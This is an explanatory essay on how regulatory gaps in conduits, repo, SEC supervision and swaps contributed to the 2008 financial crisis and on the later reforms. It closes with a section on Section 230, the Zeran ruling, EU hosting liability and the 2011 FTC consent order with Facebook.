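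Conduits' profits were thin enough that a capital requirement could erase them. Judging by two banks' disclosures, a conduit earned its sponsor about 0.1 percent of its assets a year. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding full capital would have cost roughly 0.4 percent, which would have made the business clearly unprofitable. On the same figures, the 20 percent factor that the agencies first proposed would have cost about 0.08 percent, probably leaving conduits slightly profitable. The choice between 10 and 20 percent therefore mattered much less than the decision to keep the assets out of the calculation.

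### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day the premium that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Money market funds stopped renewing their loans to conduits, and by December the conduits' outstanding commercial paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

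Nearly all the investors who left got their money back. Conduits that defaulted by the end of 2008 had issued only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007, and none of that paper carried a full liquidity or credit guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and investors $2 billion to $5 billion. Hardly any sponsors published the actual figures, so these estimates assume that conduits' assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. The size of the losses is therefore much less certain than the finding that sponsors bore almost all of them.

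Regulators had cut the capital charge for securitisation, the packaging of loans into securities for sale, because they understood it to move risk from banks to investors. Banks that sponsored conduits had kept the risk without the capital to cover it. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public bank, had $1.3 billion of core capital but had sponsored $12.5 billion of conduit paper. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August, eight days after BNP Paribas's announcement. Larger banks had more capital to absorb the losses, but they entered 2008 weaker.

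A full capital charge would not have covered the worst losses either. It would mainly have discouraged banks from setting up most conduits.

### Repo and the haircut

Investment banks had no insured deposits to lend. They funded nearly half of their assets through repurchase agreements, or repo, in which a borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short-term loan with the security as collateral. In an example from Gorton and Metrick (2010), a bank sells a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88. The extra $8 is 10 percent interest, and the $20 gap between the bond's value and the loan is the "haircut". If the bank fails to pay, the lender keeps the bond and loses money only if the bond's value has fallen by more than the haircut.

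A small change in the haircut can force a borrower to sell a great deal. Suppose a dealer has $2 of its own money and lenders ask for a haircut of 2 percent. The dealer can hold $100 of bonds, because it can borrow the other $98. In general:

bonds the dealer can hold = its own money ÷ haircut

If lenders raise the haircut to 10 percent, the same $2 supports only $20 of bonds. The dealer has to find another $8 quickly or sell $80 of bonds, although it has missed no payments and its bonds may be sound. If many dealers sell similar bonds at once, prices fall, and lenders have reason to raise the haircut again. Bigger haircuts reduce a dealer's funding much as partial withdrawals by depositors reduce a bank's.

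In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, Gorton and Metrick traced how the trouble spread from risky mortgages to bonds unrelated to housing. Banks charged each other more for loans, a sign that they doubted one another's solvency. At the same time, interest rates and haircuts rose on repo backed by these bonds. Gorton and Metrick concluded that falling asset values and rising haircuts had left the American banking system effectively insolvent for the first time since the Great Depression.

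Repo's share of the collapse is less certain. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov objected that there was too little data to know how much shadow banks had relied on repo or how much of it had disappeared in the crisis. ICMA, a trade association for the international bond market, says that Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model badly, though its members have a stake in the answer because the paper inspired proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts. The lack of data also meant that a supervisor who wanted to limit this kind of borrowing before the crisis could not have measured it reliably.

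### Relying on the firms' own measurements

Under the 1988 rules, banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to the strongest company as against a loan to one close to failure. This gave them a reason to move their safest loans elsewhere and keep the riskier ones. The revised international rules, Basel II, tied capital more closely to risk and let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default and how much the bank would lose if they did.

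Supervisors had a sensible reason to accept banks' own models, because a bank knows far more about its loans than they do. But a bank also profits from any model that lets it hold less capital, and supervisors had only small staffs to check many complicated models. Governments now face a similar problem with AI developers that test their own models.

Value at risk is a common measure of trading losses. If a firm puts its one-day value at risk at $50 million with 99 percent confidence, it expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. The figure can be the same whether the loss on that day would be $60 million or $6 billion. It also depends on the period the data come from, and a model built on data from calm years will usually make a portfolio look safe.

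Basel II does not explain what American commercial banks did with conduits, because they were still using the older rules in 2007. Several European banks had already switched to Basel II. For conduits, Basel II's standard method raised the conversion factor for liquidity guarantees from zero to 20 percent but lowered the risk weights for highly rated securities.

Regulators also relied on credit ratings. A AAA rating cut a bank's capital requirement by four-fifths, and money market funds could buy conduit paper only because it had a top rating. Rating agencies earned most of their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated, and an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another.

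The same arrangement had caused less trouble with ordinary company bonds, perhaps because few single companies mattered much to an agency's income. Mortgage securities came in large numbers from a fairly small group of banks, which gave those banks more influence. The agencies may also have made honest mistakes, as they had little experience of what happens to such securities when house prices fall nationwide. An index of AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) dropped by up to 60 percent, though this overstates how wrong the ratings were, because prices in a panic also reflect forced sales. Conflicts of interest and bad forecasts are very hard to tell apart as causes of the errors, and regulators had written the ratings into their rules without a good way to check for either.

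### The SEC's voluntary programme

The five largest independent investment banks were Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities and held customers' accounts, but it did not supervise the parent companies or many of their other businesses.

In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise each group as a whole. The firms had reason to accept because the European Union had threatened to restrict American groups that lacked such supervision at home, and because joining let them use their own models to calculate their broker-dealers' capital. The parent company had to keep capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets under the Basel standards, and hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive for a year without unsecured loans.

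The programme formally let the SEC oversee much more of the firms' business, but only about 25 people worked on it. Teams of three monitored each firm, mostly through meetings and the firm's own reports.

Bear Stearns met all of the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed in March 2008, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The firm had to hold $5 billion of liquid assets, and early that month it had about $21 billion. Then its lenders stopped renewing even its secured loans, including some backed by safe government-agency securities. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding on 14 March, and two days later JP Morgan agreed to buy the firm.

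The SEC had prepared for the possibility that a firm would lose its unsecured loans over a year, but it had assumed that anyone with good collateral could always borrow against it. Erik Sirri, who ran the responsible division, later told a Senate subcommittee that supervisors had not expected a run on a well-capitalised securities firm with high-quality assets (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2009). Bear Stearns had been less confident. By late 2006 it was using a 60-day forecast that did not assume secured loans would always be available, and it was trying to get lenders to commit to them in advance.

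The Inspector General also found risks that the SEC's staff had noticed and done little about:

- Bear Stearns' mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits, but the staff made no effort to reduce them.
- The firm's assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of roughly 3 percent in their value would have wiped the capital out. The staff knew that the ratio was high and did not ask the firm to lower it.
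- Bear Stearns was slow to review its mortgage models, had too few risk managers, and seated them so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt.

The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them, and it let the firms' internal auditors do checks that its rule required external auditors to do.

The Inspector General did not claim that any of these lapses caused the collapse. Lenders might well have pulled out even if the firm had held fewer mortgages. Still, the lapses were mainly failures to use information the SEC already had. GAO later reviewed examination files from a limited number of institutions and found that bank and securities regulators had identified numerous weaknesses in risk management before the crisis.

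It is less clear whether the SEC could have forced Bear Stearns to change. Basel II called for supervisors to require more than the minimum capital from a risky firm, but the SEC's staff acted as if they had no such mandate while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent. The programme was also voluntary, which may have made them reluctant to push. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended it in September 2008, after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. He said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. By then the SEC had hardly any firms left to supervise under the programme. Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

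### Did the SEC lift a 12-to-1 leverage cap?

The SEC's 2004 rule loosened capital requirements for the investment banks. Many accounts of the crisis wrongly claim that it abolished a 12-to-1 limit on their borrowing and let them go to 30 to 1 or more. RealClearMarkets' *The SEC Killed Wall Street On April 28, 2004* (2009) is typical, except that it puts the old limit at 15 to 1.

The 33-to-1 figure for Bear Stearns compares total assets with capital across the whole group, which had never had a leverage cap. The old rule applied to the broker-dealer and offered a choice of two tests, neither of which used that ratio. Broker-dealers could keep their debts below 15 times their "net capital", with 12 times as an early-warning level, or hold net capital of at least 2 percent of what customers owed them. The SEC did not change the 12-to-1 test.

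The SEC's 2004 rule change altered how participating firms calculated net capital (Kwak, 2012, *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*). A broker-dealer starts with its net worth and subtracts an allowance for the risk that its securities will lose value. Before 2004, the SEC fixed these deductions for each type of security. The new rule let participating firms calculate them with their own models, which the SEC expected to reduce the deductions by about 40 percent on average.

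A broker-dealer with a net worth of $10 billion and deductions of $5 billion has net capital of $5 billion. If its deductions fall by 40 percent, to $3 billion, its net capital rises to $7 billion even though it owns the same securities. The parent company could then move up to $2 billion into other businesses and borrow more there.

No one knows how much this added to the firms' borrowing. Leverage rose at all five after 2004, but it had been about as high in 1998. Kwak replies that 1998, the year of the LTCM crisis, is a poor benchmark for safety, but concedes that the rule's effect may have been small. A better criticism of the SEC is that when it began supervising each firm's whole corporate group in 2004, it did not set a leverage limit, although bank regulators had one.

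### The run on money market funds

Money market funds had bought much of the short-term debt that conduits and other shadow banks relied on, and were open to runs themselves. A fund promised to redeem its shares for $1 each on demand, and it could keep that price as long as its assets were worth within half a cent of $1 per share. The SEC limited what funds could buy, but the funds held no capital against losses and had no deposit insurance.

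When Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt, a little over 1 percent of the fund's roughly $62 billion. If the debt was worthless and all the investors shared the loss, each would lose just over one cent on the dollar. But an investor who got out early at the full $1 a share left the loss to the others. If half the investors did so, the rest would lose about two and a half cents on the dollar. The next day the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

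Investors in similar funds withdrew about $300 billion within a week, without waiting to find out what those funds owned. The funds stopped buying all but the shortest commercial paper, which ordinary companies used to pay wages and suppliers. On 19 September the Federal Reserve began lending banks the money to buy conduit paper from the funds, and the Treasury promised to guarantee existing balances in the funds, although they had paid nothing in advance for this insurance.

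## How much of the 2008 crisis the regulatory gaps explain

In 2009 Congress appointed a ten-member commission to find the causes of the crisis, and in January 2011 its members gave three different answers. The six Democratic appointees blamed failures of regulation and management. Three of the four Republican appointees blamed a combination of ten causes, several of them international. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy. If Wallison was right, closing the regulatory gaps around swaps and shadow banking would have made little difference.

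### Three answers from one commission

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that better decisions by firms and officials could have prevented the crisis. They called the 2000 law on swaps "a key turning point" and argued that thirty years of deregulation had left shadow banking and private derivatives without proper oversight. They also blamed reckless managers, heavy borrowing, careless mortgage lending and the rating agencies. They listed many failures and mostly did not rank them, so it is hard to tell which ones were necessary for the crisis.

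Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, objected to explanations that list too many causes: "When everything is important, nothing is." Their account begins in the late 1990s, when China and the oil producers lent their savings to America and Europe and made borrowing cheap. Investors began to accept lower returns for risky loans. Lenders made mortgages that many borrowers could not repay, and rating agencies rated the resulting securities as safe. Large firms then bet heavily on housing with little capital and with loans they had to renew every few days. When house prices fell, some firms threatened to bring down others that had lent to them. Many more got into trouble at the same time because they had made the same bet.

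The best evidence against blaming the crisis on gaps in US regulation comes from other countries. Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, and large banks failed or needed rescue in about ten European countries, some of which had stricter rules than the United States. In Britain, Ireland and Spain, regulated lenders financed the bad loans. In the United States, Wachovia suffered a run even though it was an insured bank with several federal supervisors. The SEC's weak programme for investment banks cannot explain the bubbles and bank failures abroad or the run on Wachovia.

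The comparison limits how much American gaps can explain, but it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. International capital rules favoured highly rated securities on both sides of the Atlantic, and Hennessey and colleagues counted those rules among the more important problems. Some German banks failed because of American mortgage securities that they had funded through conduits. Spain's experience suggests that closing one gap would not have been enough. Its regulators required full capital for conduits, so its banks sponsored none, but they lent heavily to domestic property developers and many later needed rescue.

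### The housing-policy explanation

Wallison's *Dissenting Statement* (2011) argues that the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy. In 1992 Congress told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, to support more lending to people on modest incomes, and the housing department later pressed them to do more. Wallison argued that competition for these borrowers lowered lending standards across the market, until 27 million loans, about half of all American mortgages, were subprime or otherwise risky.

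Wallison's *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), a presentation to a banking conference, attributes 19.2 million of those loans to federal agencies, Fannie and Freddie, and lenders acting under government programmes, and 7.8 million to everyone else. This private share is 29 percent by number of loans and 41 percent by value, or $1.9 trillion out of $4.6 trillion.

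The count also groups very different loans together. Among borrowers with similarly weak credit scores, the Commission's staff found that about 6 percent of the loans Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with about 28 percent of the loans that private firms had packaged into securities. Fannie and Freddie's own mortgage securities kept essentially all their value, so those securities did not cause the investment banks to collapse.

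In *The subprime crisis*, Avery and Brevoort (2011) tested the housing-policy explanation more directly. Fannie and Freddie's targets gave credit for loans in neighbourhoods below a set income limit, and so did the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve the areas where they take deposits. Neighbourhoods just below and just above the limit were much alike, but lenders had an extra reason to lend in those just below it. If the policies had caused reckless lending, loans in those neighbourhoods should have been noticeably worse. Avery and Brevoort found little evidence of this. Areas that relied more on lenders covered by the Act had fewer overdue loans.

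This is good evidence against a direct effect but weaker evidence against Wallison's broader claim, because a policy that lowered standards everywhere would have affected both sides of the line equally. Fannie and Freddie also helped the boom as investors. They bought 40 percent of private subprime securities in 2004, according to Commission figures quoted in The American Spectator's *Peter Wallison vs. FCIC*. But Wallison also maintained that other countries' bubbles had deflated with only small housing losses, even though property lending brought down most of Ireland's large banks.

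### Stout and Stulz on the 2000 Act

The law professor Lynn Stout argued in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011) that Congress caused the crisis by removing a centuries-old restraint. She rejected the idea that law had failed to "keep pace" with finance.

Stout called the 2000 Act both necessary and sufficient to explain the crisis. Courts used to enforce derivatives that offset an existing risk, such as an airline's contract to fix its fuel costs, but not bets between speculators on the oil price, which create a risk that neither side had before. Because a speculator who lost could refuse to pay, speculators moved to exchanges, whose clearing houses demanded collateral and guaranteed payment. The Commodity Exchange Act later made the exchanges compulsory. The 2000 Act let large investors enforce speculative swaps without an exchange, and the market's notional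 amount then grew to more than $670 trillion by 2008. Stout pointed out that all the subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 came to only $1.3 trillion, which she thought far too little to explain the damage unless swaps had multiplied it.

Her history supports the view that the regulatory lag in swaps was a choice, but the claim about causes goes too far. Most of the $670 trillion was in interest-rate contracts, which brought down none of the big firms in 2008. LTCM nearly collapsed two years before the Act, so swaps could also be dangerous under the old exemption.

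Notional amounts also exaggerate how much the bets multiplied. Stulz (2009), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis*, gives the example of a hedge fund that buys protection on $10 million of a bank's debt. The dealer who sells it offloads the risk by buying the same protection from a second dealer, who buys it from a third, who buys it from another fund. The four contracts have a combined notional amount of $40 million. If the bank defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the last seller's $6 million passes along the chain to the first buyer, and the dealers in between break even.

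Stout's point about multiplied bets is still serious. Any number of people can bet on the same bond, even though it can lose its value only once. Banks built "synthetic" securities that held no mortgages but sold swaps on mortgage bonds, so they paid out as if they held mortgages. Stulz answers, as do Hennessey and colleagues, that one side of a swap gains whatever the other loses. The gains and losses do cancel out in total, but it matters a great deal who loses. If five banks each have $50 million of capital and sell protection on the same bond, and each has to pay out $60 million, the buyers gain $300 million and all five banks fail.

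Swaps could have made the crisis worse without adding to total losses if the firms that failed had lost their money on swaps. Stout attributed the collapse of Bear Stearns and the other investment banks largely to derivatives, but Stulz disagreed. Lenders abandoned Bear Stearns and Lehman because they feared that the firms' assets were worth less than their debts, and both firms owned a lot of mortgages and mortgage securities outright.

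The swaps that other firms had written on Lehman's debt also did not cause the disaster many people expected. The industry's central registry held $72 billion of them, and sellers owed more than 91 cents on the dollar. But most firms had both bought and sold protection, so only $5.2 billion changed hands through the registry. Wallison noted that the Commission had also found no sign of large losses from the contracts Lehman itself had entered into as a dealer.

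Stulz saw more danger in swaps than his conclusion suggests. He explained that a dealer's failure could do serious damage even if its bets balanced perfectly, because its clients would lose their protection and have to replace it during a panic. Since nobody could see who was exposed to whom, each firm might sensibly stop dealing with all the others. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The lack of information probably hurt regulators more than the lack of limits on speculation, at least in Lehman's case.

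### AIG as the test case

The insurer AIG is the best evidence for blaming the 2000 Act. One of its subsidiaries sold credit default swaps on the safest slices of packaged loans, which would lose money only after all the slices below them had been wiped out. By June 2008 it had sold $411 billion of these swaps, including $55 billion on securities containing subprime mortgages. AIG collected the fees and did not pass the risk on to anyone.

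AIG ran out of cash before it had to pay for many defaults. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral if the insured securities fell in price or if its own credit rating dropped. Stulz compares this to a hurricane insurer having to find the money while the storm is still approaching, whereas a normal insurer pays nothing if the storm turns back out to sea. AIG had handed over $16.5 billion by August 2008. In mid-September, rating agencies downgraded the company and it owed another $14.5 billion, which it did not have. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on 16 September, and the government's total commitment eventually passed $180 billion.

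Under the 2000 Act, no agency could demand reports or capital for these swaps simply because they were swaps. But AIG did have a federal supervisor. Because it owned a small savings bank, the whole group fell under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw mortgage lenders. A senior official there admitted to the Senate in March 2009 that the agency had not foreseen how concentrated AIG's risks were. The Commission's majority described firms' freedom to choose their regulators as a "race to the weakest supervisor", and AIG fits that description well.

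Bank regulators had also helped create demand for AIG's swaps, because in some countries they let a bank hold less capital against a security if it bought protection from AIG. This complicates Stout's argument, since a bank that insures a bond it owns is hedging, and by her own account the old courts enforced hedges. Many of AIG's swaps might therefore have been valid without the 2000 Act. The Act did prevent the CFTC from later attaching reporting requirements to such contracts, but the agency might never have done so.

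AIG was also losing money in a business unrelated to swaps. Its life insurance companies owned large amounts of safe bonds, which they lent to banks and dealers for cash. An insurer might lend a bond worth $100 and receive $102. The borrower can return the bond at short notice and ask for its $102 back, so a cautious insurer keeps the money somewhere safe. If the insurer instead buys mortgage securities with the $102, and they have fallen to $70 when the borrower returns the bond, it is $32 short. AIG put much of the cash it received into mortgage securities, and in September 2008 many borrowers wanted their cash back.

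The economists McDonald and Paulson estimated in 2015 that AIG had lost more than $30 billion on swaps and at least $21 billion on securities lending. They concluded that the lending had threatened the solvency of AIG's life insurers. State regulators had full authority over those companies. Stout wrote that state insurance law did not seem to have played any role in the crisis, which may be fair for the swaps but is hard to accept for the lending. AIG faced runs on both businesses at once, and Congress had put only the swaps out of regulators' reach.

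Wallison called AIG an outlier, and a Cato Institute paper likewise says that derivatives played only a minor role except at AIG. No other firm sold unhedged protection on quite the same scale. But the specialised bond insurers, known as monolines, made the same mistake. They had guaranteed huge amounts of subprime debt that they could not pay for, and several of them failed.

### Powers that regulators did not use

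The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." The majority's main example was mortgage lending.

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 required the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage lending, whether or not the lender was a bank. For years the Fed used this power only narrowly. In 2001 it tightened the rules for loans whose interest or fees exceeded a certain threshold, and its economists expected the change to cover up to 38 percent of subprime loans. Lenders adjusted their prices to stay just below the threshold, and the rules covered only about 1 percent. The Fed could have responded to this simple regulatory arbitrage by lowering the threshold or by regulating all subprime loans.

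Only in July 2008, when subprime lending had nearly stopped, did the Federal Reserve bar lenders from making higher-priced loans without checking that borrowers could repay them. Consumer groups had complained to the Fed for years. Around 2000 one of its own governors, Edward Gramlich, had urged Chairman Alan Greenspan to send examiners into banks' consumer-lending affiliates. Greenspan declined because he doubted that examiners would find much and worried that inspections would make shady lenders look respectable.

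Some states had acted sooner. Georgia passed a strict law against predatory lending in 2002. In January 2004 the OCC declared that such laws did not apply to national banks or their subsidiaries. The Office of Thrift Supervision had already done the same for savings banks. The OCC argued that banks operating across the country needed a single set of rules. That is a reasonable aim if the federal rules are adequate, but the federal rules on mortgages were not, so the two agencies removed a safeguard and put very little in its place.

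How much harm this did is uncertain. The override did not cover independent lenders such as New Century and Ameriquest, which made many of the worst loans. States could still regulate those companies, but Hennessey and colleagues thought the states had mostly done it badly.

The majority also said that the SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital. This example is more disputable, because Hennessey and colleagues denied that a voluntary programme gave the SEC that power.

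Nobody can say what percentage of the crisis regulatory gaps explain, but the evidence supports a rough ranking. Gaps in authority explain a good deal about AIG's swaps and about why officials understood so little of the panic as it spread. They explain much less about the bad mortgages, which the Fed had the authority to restrict years earlier. A strict mortgage rule would have removed many of the loans behind the worst securities, but it would still have left America exposed to cheap foreign money and to European banks with bubbles of their own. The crisis would probably still have come in some form, but it would very likely have been smaller.

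### What the reforms changed

Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, reversed much of the 2000 Act. It let the CFTC and the SEC require firms to put standard swaps through a clearing house. Dealers had to register, and firms had to report their swaps to central databases. Regulators also set collateral rules for swaps that did not go through a clearing house.

A clearing house takes collateral from both sides of a swap at the start, revalues the contract every day and collects the difference from the side that has lost money. With clearing, a seller like AIG would have had to pay from the first day, in smaller and earlier instalments. But a clearing requirement alone would probably not have covered AIG's swaps, because they were custom-made and hard to value daily. The registration, reporting and collateral rules would have mattered more.

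Congress left large exceptions in the law. A company that uses swaps to hedge commercial risk doesn't have to clear them, though financial firms generally cannot use this exception. Stout worried in 2011 that the CFTC could weaken the law by defining commercial risk broadly or by exempting whole classes of swap. In 2012 the Treasury exempted most foreign-exchange swaps.

Still, the change has been large. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, fifteen years after Born asked whether swaps should use clearing houses. Surveys by the Bank for International Settlements in the mid-2020s showed that clearing houses cleared roughly three-quarters of outstanding interest-rate derivatives and well over half of credit default swaps, which had no clearing before the crisis. The share was only a few percent for foreign-exchange contracts. Clearing also concentrates risk in a handful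 of institutions, whose collapse would be worse than any single dealer's.

Shadow banking has been harder to contain, partly because it is a way of borrowing rather than a particular product. The SEC reformed money market funds in 2010 and again in 2014, when it let some of them charge fees or suspend withdrawals in a crisis. Investors ran again in March 2020, perhaps faster because they feared being locked in, and the Federal Reserve rescued the funds a second time. In 2023 the SEC corrected its mistake with another small step, abolishing the power to suspend withdrawals, but only after the 2020 run had exposed the problem.

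The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, counted about $257 trillion in non-bank finance at the end of 2024, roughly half of the world's financial assets. Because this total includes pension funds and insurers, most of it is not shadow banking in the sense that mattered in 2008. The Board's narrower measure, which covers activities that could suffer bank-like runs, comes to more than $70 trillion.

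Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has grown especially fast. Going into 2026, estimates of its size ranged from about $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion depending on what they included, which suggests that it is hard to measure. The funds are safer than conduits in one important way because most lock up their investors' money for years. But banks lend to the funds, and some funds now sold to individuals allow limited withdrawals every quarter. Tighter bank rules after 2008 probably pushed some of this lending out of banks, much as earlier capital rules had encouraged conduits.

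### Laws made in a crisis

Wallison complained that Congress had passed Dodd-Frank six months before its own commission on the crisis could report. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues more generally that after a crash, legislators have to act quickly, know little about its causes and tend to adopt proposals that already existed. She therefore wants financial laws passed in a crisis to expire after a few years unless Congress re-enacts them after a proper review.

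John Coffee of Columbia University answered in 2012 that Romano's proposal to have laws expire automatically after five years would undo most reform. Banks always have strong reasons to lobby, while the millions of people a crash would hurt are scattered and usually pay no attention. Only a crisis makes them angry enough to outweigh the industry, and the anger soon fades. To get rid of a law, the banks would only have to block its renewal when hardly anyone else was watching.

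Later events mostly support Coffee's view. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a Dodd-Frank rule that kept certain swaps out of insured banks, attaching the repeal to a large spending bill as it had done with the 2000 Act. In 2018 it exempted many mid-sized banks from stricter oversight. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the change, failed in a run in March 2023, though the Federal Reserve, in its own review, also blamed supervisors for being slow to act on problems they had seen at the bank.

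Romano is right that legislators in a panic know too little, but they don't always legislate carefully in calm times either. Congress passed the 2000 Act during a boom and still rushed the final text through. A fixed date for review would address much of her concern. If the old law stayed in force until Congress voted to change it, the industry would not get the easy victory that Coffee feared.

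## How social media grew under legal immunity, consent orders and voluntary codes

In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. This was its most important decision about social media, and for the next two decades it passed no general law on how the industry should behave. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with consumer protection and competition, negotiated with companies one at a time, and the European Union agreed on voluntary codes with them.

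### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, as the publisher of an anonymous message accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. CompuServe, a rival that did not review its forums, had won a similar case in 1991. The two rulings made it safest for an online service not to moderate at all.

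Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to remove this penalty. Under its first main provision, no online service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided (official text on GovInfo). The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

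If a user falsely writes that a restaurant poisoned its customers, the restaurant can sue the user but not the site. If the site deletes the post, the user usually can't sue it successfully either. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and copyright owners have a separate system for getting material taken down.

### How *Zeran* widened the immunity

Section 230 left open whether a site is liable when it knows that a post is defamatory and leaves it up. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads, called AOL repeatedly over four days while abusive calls kept coming in, according to *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, a case summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He then sued AOL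 for taking too long to remove the messages, failing to screen for new ones and refusing to post retractions.

Zeran argued that AOL was like a bookshop, which is not responsible for every book it stocks but can be liable once it knows one is defamatory. Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument in the appeals court's opinion in *Zeran v. America Online*. He reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 covered AOL whether or not it had notice. He also thought liability after notice would harm speech. A service would have to investigate every complaint or delete the post, and deleting is easier, so anyone could silence a critic by complaining.

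FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objects that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute by reading a broad aim of promoting free speech into a law meant to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020. The criticism has some force, because Congress could have mentioned distributors and did not. But courts almost everywhere followed *Zeran*, and a House committee approved of it by name in 2002. Even if the wide immunity began as a judge's reading, Congress had plenty of time to correct it.

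### From message boards to ranked feeds

Prodigy's users posted about 60,000 messages a day, and readers went to a board and looked through what was there, whereas a modern feed chooses what its users see. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how TikTok's algorithm searches the app's videos and uses a user's behaviour to predict what she will most want to see next. Users spend more than 70 percent of their time on TikTok in that feed. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends.

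The text of Section 230 does not distinguish between storing a post and recommending it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's material to people likely to act on it. Two of the three appeals judges held that publishers have always arranged other people's content for an audience, so Section 230 protected Facebook. The third, Robert Katzmann, thought Facebook's friend and group suggestions were its own messages.

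The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* but decided the case in 2023 without answering it. In 2024 another appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" that the app's feed had shown her. A third appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a case against Facebook's owner, Meta. Nearly thirty years after Congress passed the law, American judges still disagreed about whether it covers recommendation feeds, the industry's main product.

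An exception for algorithms would be hard to draft, because search engines also rank other people's pages and even a chronological feed follows a rule that somebody chose. Even with an exception, a plaintiff would have to prove that the recommendation caused the harm. But the judges were extending a rule written for an older activity, passive hosting, to companies that select what billions of people see.

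### Europe's notice rule

In its e-Commerce Directive of 2000, the EU adopted the rule that Wilkinson had rejected. A host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it loses that protection unless it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it. The directive also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

Wilkinson's worry about complaints turned out to be reasonable. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on ten Dutch hosting services, then complained to each in the name of an invented copyright holder. Seven took it down. Ten is a small sample, but the hosts had good reason to remove the text, since keeping it up exposed them to legal risk and brought them almost no benefit.

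The directive gave hosts a reason not to search their sites for illegal posts. A search might give a company the knowledge that made it liable, so it could be safer to wait for complaints. Its liability rule also did nothing about legal posts that were false or harmful, which included most disinformation.

Facebook and YouTube became as dominant in Europe as in America, and European governments soon had much the same complaints about them. This suggests that the breadth of American immunity explains less than its critics often claim. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the companies designed their products at home under American law and then offered nearly the same ones everywhere.

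### The 2011 Facebook settlement

Section 230 did not protect companies that lied about their own conduct. The United States had no general privacy law, so the FTC used its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It usually could not fine a company for a first offence, but it could negotiate a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding conditions, usually without admitting fault. If the company broke the order, the FTC could then seek penalties.

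In November 2011 the FTC announced such a settlement with Facebook, after complaints from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups. The FTC's complaint had eight counts. In December 2009, for example, Facebook had made public, without warning users, some information they might have marked private, such as their friend lists. It had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. It had also told users they could limit a post to "Friends Only", although apps their friends used could still collect it.

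The order barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required it to get their express consent before overriding their settings. Facebook had to set up a privacy programme and have an outside assessor certify it every two years for 20 years. Each violation could cost up to $16,000. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* recounts that the group asked the FTC to strengthen the terms, including by requiring Facebook to restore the settings users had before the 2009 change and by making the assessments public. The FTC made the order final in August 2012.

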